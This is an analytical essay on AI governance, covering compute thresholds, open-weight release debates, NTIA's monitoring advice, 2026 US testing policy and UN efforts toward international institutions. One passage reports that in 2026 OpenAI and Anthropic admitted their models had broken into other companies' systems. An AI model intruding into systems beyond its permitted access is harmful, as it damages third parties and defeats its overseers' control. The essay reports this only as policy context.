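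Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixteenth of the threshold, so its developer would have had nothing to report. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. But a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to whether it crosses the threshold, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the total would fall to 5.1 × 10^24, about a twentieth of the threshold.

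The comment mistakenly describes the metric as floating point operations per second, which is a speed, whereas the order's figure is a total number of operations. A computing cluster that performs 10^19 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. NTIA made a similar mistake in July. Neither mistake affects the argument, but a regulator who copied the wording into a rule would be measuring the computer's speed instead of the amount of computation used to train the model.

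The members offer Stable Diffusion 2, an open image-generation model, as a counterexample to the order. It takes far less computation to train than many prominent language models, yet they think its risks deserve attention. NTIA's report supports their view, describing how people use open models with well under 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented. NTIA also gives an example of how quickly such thresholds go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beats its older Llama 2 model with 70 billion on a number of benchmarks.

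So the working group wants officials to consider other metrics too, such as a model's scores on particular tests and how widely people rely on it. It points out that an evaluation can be either the action or the metric. It is the action when a model that used a lot of computation has to undergo a test, and the metric when passing a test of hacking skill triggers a further action. The two uses can form a sensible sequence, with an easy measure first and a more demanding one for the few models that exceed it. The group doesn't say what the last action in the sequence should be.

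### Who could sign, and what they left undecided

The signatories included Hendrycks and Tallinn, from the catastrophic-risk camp, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher known for his work on open language models. Hendrycks and Tallinn could accept the call for testing before release and the acknowledgement that developers can't withdraw an open model when a new danger appears. The presumption in favour of openness and the rejection of wholesale restrictions were acceptable to Lambert. None of them had to agree to a case in which the government would stop a release.

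Suppose a company wants to publish a model, and evaluators find that it triples the number of novices who can write a workable plan for a biological attack. Under the working group's proposals, the company would have delayed the release, the evaluators would have had good access, and the right specialists would know the result. But the comment doesn't establish whether the company may then publish the model, what finding would justify withholding the weights for good, or whether the decision belongs to the company, an agency, a court or Congress. The group asks the government to describe its main concerns more clearly, which leaves the hardest part to the government, even though it had asked for advice.

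This is excusable, because the evidence in early 2024 was thin and any figure the members chose would soon have looked foolish. A delay can also be useful even if release always follows. If a model is good at finding security holes in software, defenders who get it two months early can fix many of them before attackers have a copy. But two months would do little to help defenders prepare for a pathogen. The members could also have said who should decide without knowing what the decision should be. They probably could not have agreed on that either, since people who distrust regulators would answer differently from people who distrust companies.

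Four months later, a partly overlapping group reached the same point and acknowledged it more openly. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, had gathered experts in Italy that April, including staff of Meta and Google DeepMind. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) lists their seven points of agreement and seventeen open questions. Deep Ganguli, Helen Toner and Solaiman signed both this paper and the working group's document. The Carnegie paper adopts the term "precautionary friction", and its signatories went slightly further than the working group by agreeing that some models, mostly future ones, may warrant more restrictive release. They also judged, tentatively, that no major AI company had yet released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have. They left for further debate who should take part in such decisions and with what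 authority, and described the decisions as value judgements that better testing would inform but not settle.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

NTIA published its own conclusions on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 comments. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Developers could continue to publish weights in the meantime.

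NTIA's position was more permissive than the working group's. It did not ask for a general delay before models were released, though it did want the government to define which ones should be tested first. Its main safeguard was early warning of dangerous abilities. Closed models usually gain an ability before open models do, and NTIA called the time between the "policymaking runway". Officials who found a dangerous ability in a closed model could use that time to prepare for open models that had it too. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the staff or knowledge to do this for many of the risks.

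On the question that the working group avoided, however, NTIA was bolder. An appendix works through a sample rule for AI that helps people make weapons, and says who would act on it. The working group's four parts fit it well:

| Part of the threshold | Executive order, October 2023 | NTIA's sample rule, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it should capture | Highly capable models | Models that let more people make a weapon |
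| Metric | Operations used in training | Education the user needs, and how hard the materials are to get |
| Value | 10^26 | For example, a master's degree and a specialist supplier with no legal restrictions |
| Action | Report to the government | Consider restricting the weights or the materials |

If the law already tightly controlled those materials, the same model would trigger no action. The agency responsible for the risk would choose among the options. NTIA offered the rule only as an illustration, and a real one would need far better evidence about what novices can do. Still, the example shows that a public document could specify a finding, a response and a decision-maker without banning open models.

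The working group had little visible effect on this. Three footnotes in NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, the chapter that weighs restriction against monitoring and promotion, cite the group's comment. They concern the secure storage of research, the benefits of openness for innovation, and the role of open resources in science. NTIA cites other commenters on friction and staged release.

### Open weights in late 2026

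The runway matters more now than it did in 2024 because open models have become much stronger. The best of them come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the gap as closing rapidly and warns that current rules are not equipped for models whose safeguards users can remove.

Chinese competition has changed the American argument over open models. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions". According to Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, the letter warned that limits would drive users to Chinese systems. A longer essay in Just Security makes the same case, arguing that most governments and universities can't afford to build a leading model, so they will adapt an open one, which will be Chinese if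 it isn't American. This argument is strong against a general ban on American open models but much weaker against a few weeks of testing, which would be unlikely to make a university choose a Chinese model.

A newer objection to openness concerns investment rather than misuse. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued after a release of Kimi, a Chinese open model, that open weights slow progress because companies will invest less in a leading model if others give similar ones away. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommended a mixture of open and closed models. Companies on both sides have a financial interest, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones.

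Federal policy, which had already changed course in 2025, now favours American open models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies the framework for these tests. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relies on American press reports, the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. American open models are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports, though the government may review some later if their abilities jump. The terms are hard to check because the White House had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)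 appeared.

The US government treats Chinese open models differently. Officials had considered export controls and other restrictions on them in response to claims that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. As of mid-October, the government had not put the developers on its main trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The measures Zhou describes are mostly support for American competitors and bans on government purchases, which do not stop people outside the government from downloading the models.

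A month of optional testing before release is very close to what the working group meant by precautionary friction. But the government applies it to closed models, whose developers can withdraw them, and exempts American open models, which nobody can withdraw. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a withdrawal from the same summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. A similar order about an open model would stop its developer from distributing it but leave every downloaded copy working.

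The exemption can be defended on grounds similar to NTIA's runway. Tests of the leading closed models show what open ones may soon be able to do, and the government saves its few evaluators for the models most likely to surprise them. That works only if someone acts on the warning before the open models catch up. One such warning came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Under the exemption, federal testers might not examine an open model with the same hacking skills until thousands of people had downloaded it. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position close to the working group's, that banning open models is a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

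## Global governance through existing institutions

When an American company releases a model, people soon use it in countries that had no say in how the company tested it. On 30 September 2023, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group sent its advice on global rules to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, who had called for papers on the subject. The members argue that the world already has enough principles. International bodies had been issuing guidelines on responsible AI for nearly a decade but lacked "concrete steps" to carry them out. More frameworks could divide countries among rival schemes that nobody enforces.

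The members also argue that no single institution could "solve" AI governance, because it consists of many different problems. A biased loan algorithm, a forged video of a candidate and a model that helps someone design a pathogen require different experts with different powers. Founding a global organisation is also slow, so the members would start by reviewing existing ones to see which could take on AI if governments gave them money and wider mandates. They want the UN to build on the work of the OECD, the G7, the African Union and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and advocates. Two signatories, Karine Perset and Stephanie Ifayemi, worked at the OECD and the Partnership respectively, so they knew these organisations well but also had reason to think highly of them.

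### Policy interoperability

The members propose "policy interoperability", in which countries keep their own rules but recognise one another's assessments. They first compare this to an API, the interface through which one program requests something from another. A weather app can get a forecast from another company's computers without knowing how they produced it, because the two companies have agreed on the form of the request and the answer. Two regulators could exchange safety assessments in a similar way.

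Their second comparison is with trade agreements that contain mutual recognition clauses. Under such a clause, a country accepts tests from approved laboratories abroad, so exporters don't have to repeat them. Suppose a Kenyan company wants to sell Brazil a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A Kenyan laboratory runs it on the records of 1,000 urgent patients and finds that it misses 40 of them, or 4%. Kenya allows 5% and approves the system. Brazil accepts this result but allows only 3%, so it rejects the system. The members want countries to have this kind of freedom to set their own thresholds.

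AI makes this harder than for most traded goods. A radio works the same way in Nairobi and São Paulo, but the triage system might miss more patients who describe their symptoms in Portuguese, in which case Brazil would have to repeat part of the test. In November 2026 a UN scientific panel reported that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The members also hope to extend recognition from technical assessments to "shared policy priorities". That is a much bigger step, because two governments can agree on how to count missed patients and still disagree about whether software should sort patients at all.

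The members' most developed model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards and audits whether countries meet them. National authorities, rather than ICAO, inspect individual aircraft, and the treaty that established ICAO requires countries to accept one another's certificates if these meet the minimum standards. An AI equivalent would set minimum requirements for testing, audit national regulators and specify when one country's approval counts in another.

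ICAO's standards have force because a country can refuse to let a plane land if it distrusts the authority that certified it. ICAO itself can't ground an airline. A country could refuse to let its hospitals buy an unapproved AI triage system, but it would struggle to keep out a model that anyone can download. ICAO is also an awkward precedent for a paper about using existing bodies, because governments created it as a new organisation, through a treaty they signed in 1944.

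### Finding the gaps

The members accept that some new bodies may be necessary, but they want the UN to have "a theory of what gap it is filling" before it creates one. They propose a three-step analysis for cases where the answer isn't obvious:

1. List the gaps and overlaps in AI governance, theme by theme.
2. Survey what existing international organisations are doing about each theme.
3. Assess where the UN's own expertise and mandate could add the most.

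For example, the UN could apply these steps to the danger that AI will help people make biological weapons. In the first step, it might find that several bodies discuss the danger but none tests models for it internationally. In the second, it would find that the World Health Organization responds to outbreaks, and that the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectors. In the third, it might decide to seek agreement on how to test models and leave the testing to national governments.

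The procedure would stop the UN from founding an agency just to appear active. But it doesn't establish how serious a gap must be, or how long an existing body may fail to fill it, before a new body is justified. The members also name six areas that suit the UN, including international security, human rights, climate and global health, but these are so broad that they hardly narrow the choice.

The paper gives priority to the needs of the Global South, the generally poorer countries where most of the world's people live. The members want these countries to get infrastructure and training through foreign investment, partnerships with companies, advance purchase commitments and open-source tools. They also ask for "meaningful input" from the people AI affects most, but don't propose giving them seats or votes.

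This priority conflicts with some of the organisations the members wanted to build on. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven international initiatives outside the UN, including ones from the OECD and the G7. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group had joined at least one, but 48 of the 54 African countries had joined none. Relying mainly on such bodies would have been quick but would have left out most of the people whose needs were supposed to come first.

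### The case for new institutions

Earlier in 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) described four bodies that could fill gaps in global governance.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate science panel | Little research, political pressure |
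| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and perhaps check compliance | ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Slow standard-setting, reluctant states |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

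One argument for such bodies is that a dangerous model can hurt people in other countries, so no country can protect itself by regulating only its own companies. Countries also have a reason to regulate those companies lightly. Suppose two rival powers would each accept three months of safety testing if the other did the same. Neither can see inside the other's laboratories, so each fears losing three months to a rival that cheats. They need someone to inspect both, and the OECD's principles don't provide for that. Governments also can't wait for a disaster before they act. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, which was quick by diplomatic standards. An AI agency that took four years would start work on models very different from those its founders had in mind.

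Ho and colleagues describe several ways to check compliance, some more intrusive than others. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international organisation could audit national regulators, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. The most intrusive option is to have inspectors visit large data centres, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. More intrusive checks are harder to agree on, so they also consider rewards for joining, such as access to advanced AI, and restrictions on importing AI from countries that stay out.

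The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train could be matched for $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would soon miss places that could train an equally dangerous model. This is a reason to act early, while few organisations can afford such models, but it also means that an inspection system may not work for long.

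Rumman Chowdhury signed the working group's paper and co-wrote the other with Ho and colleagues, who also thank three more of the working group's signatories: Dorothy Chou, Iason Gabriel and Sébastien Krier. Both papers use ICAO as a model, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing organisations should do the work. The papers differ on whether existing organisations have enough expertise, speed and authority to deal with advanced AI.

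Neither existing bodies nor a new agency would have a clear advantage in expertise. Few international officials in 2023 could have tested a leading model for dangerous abilities, but a new agency would have had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, many of whom worked for AI companies. Existing bodies could probably start sooner because they already have staff, budgets and members. Since either may take years to agree on a standard, Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of countries deal with urgent risks first.

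The working group's position is weakest on authority, because no existing international body could enter an AI company's premises and examine its models. Giving one that power would take a treaty, just as founding a new agency would. Starting with existing institutions therefore saves time on research, discussion and voluntary standards, but little on enforcement. A new agency would also have only the powers that the United States, China and other governments chose to give it.

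### What the UN built

Less than a month after the working group's paper, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The Center for American Progress announced in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Named as U.S. Member of New U.N. Advisory Body* that Nelson was a member, serving in a personal capacity. Her membership would help explain any resemblance between the two groups' advice, but it doesn't show that the paper influenced the other 38 members.

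The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reached largely similar conclusions in its final report, published in September 2024. It found "no shortage of documents and dialogues" and called for national rules that could work together. It wanted the UN to act as a clearing house for technical standards instead of writing more of them. It decided against proposing a powerful AI agency for the time being. Its consultations had suggested that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. It added that this might change if the risks became more acute.

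However, the report also recommended several new arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and an AI office within the UN. These recommendations depart less from the working group's advice than they appear to, because the advisory body had done much of what the gap analysis requires. It had surveyed existing initiatives and found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, so it could explain what each new arrangement was for.

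The clearest result is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members the following February. The panel closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues had proposed. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored that proposal, and Maria Ressa, whom the working group had thanked for her insights in 2023. The panel's first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

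Bengio was already leading the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that some 30 countries supported, so the working group might have asked whether the world needed this panel. The best argument for the panel is that it belongs to all UN members, including the many countries that had no part in earlier efforts. The AI panel must report every year, so it has less time for review than the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years over each round of assessments.

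The panel's history also shows a weakness in relying on existing institutions. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations. They fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own and weaken those of other agencies. Governments therefore wanted to limit the UN to administrative support for the panel. The working group's proposed review of which agencies could take on AI would have had to rely partly on information from agencies that wanted the job.

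### A global framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to negotiate a global framework for managing AI risks. He urged them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's news service quoted a more cautious request, to "begin discussions". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry out these measures alone.

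Much of this fits the working group's advice. Guterres told the Security Council the next day that he wanted to use the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, which had first met in July, instead of starting again. He also cited aviation as a technology that people trust because governments hold its makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The dialogue had also helped the Global South. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI.

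Other parts of the call are closer to the position of Ho and colleagues. Independent oversight of advanced models would need more authority than any existing body has. Guterres said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for the shift of power from governments to companies. The framework could also become another document of the kind the working group had warned about. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to finish the negotiations.

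Two leaders at the summit suggested ways to enforce the rules. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept certain safety principles before they could sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to have the right to shut off a model as a condition of sale. Both proposals resemble a country's power to refuse an unsafe plane permission to land. France, as part of the European Union's large market, could probably get companies to comply. Barbados would have much less leverage on its own, which gives small countries a practical reason to want common rules.

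Countries still seemed far from agreeing on the UN's role that week. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected, as did Canada, which called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue.

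### The listening session for the US AI Safety Institute

Common approaches to testing also require people who can test models, and in 2024 most public bodies hiring them were national. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had founded in November 2023, was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. On 13 September 2024, Nelson's Lab held a session for researchers and advocates to advise the institute's leaders. The working group did not host the session, but the Lab's summary cites the group's paper on open models.

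The Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organisations. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance, RAND, Stanford, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University in Senegal and the Equiano Institute in South Africa. No leading AI developer is on the list. Nelson and Christine Custis moderated, under a rule against attributing remarks to particular speakers. The summary therefore records themes from the discussion and can't be read as a joint position of the participants, let alone of the working group.

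Participants wanted the institute to explain its mission more clearly, and the network to explain what powers it had and what it would not cover. They accepted that threats to national security and cybersecurity mattered, but asked both bodies to also cover harms already happening, such as biased language models and failures in water systems. They also wanted anthropologists and other social scientists among the evaluators. Someone who knows a language well may notice nuances that a model misses, and such gaps can make the model's safeguards easier to bypass. One participant took the sociotechnical view that safety is not a property of a model.

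They supported shared benchmarks and testing methods but doubted that countries could agree on how much risk to accept. Policy interoperability doesn't require such agreement, as the triage example shows.

The network met in San Francisco that November with ten members, including Kenya and the European Union. Its members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Participants in the Lab's session had also worried about the misuse of such content. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. The participants had asked for something close to this exercise.

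In June 2025, after the change of government, the Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. This made the centre's mission clearer, but also narrower than the participants wanted, with little room for bias and other everyday harms. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
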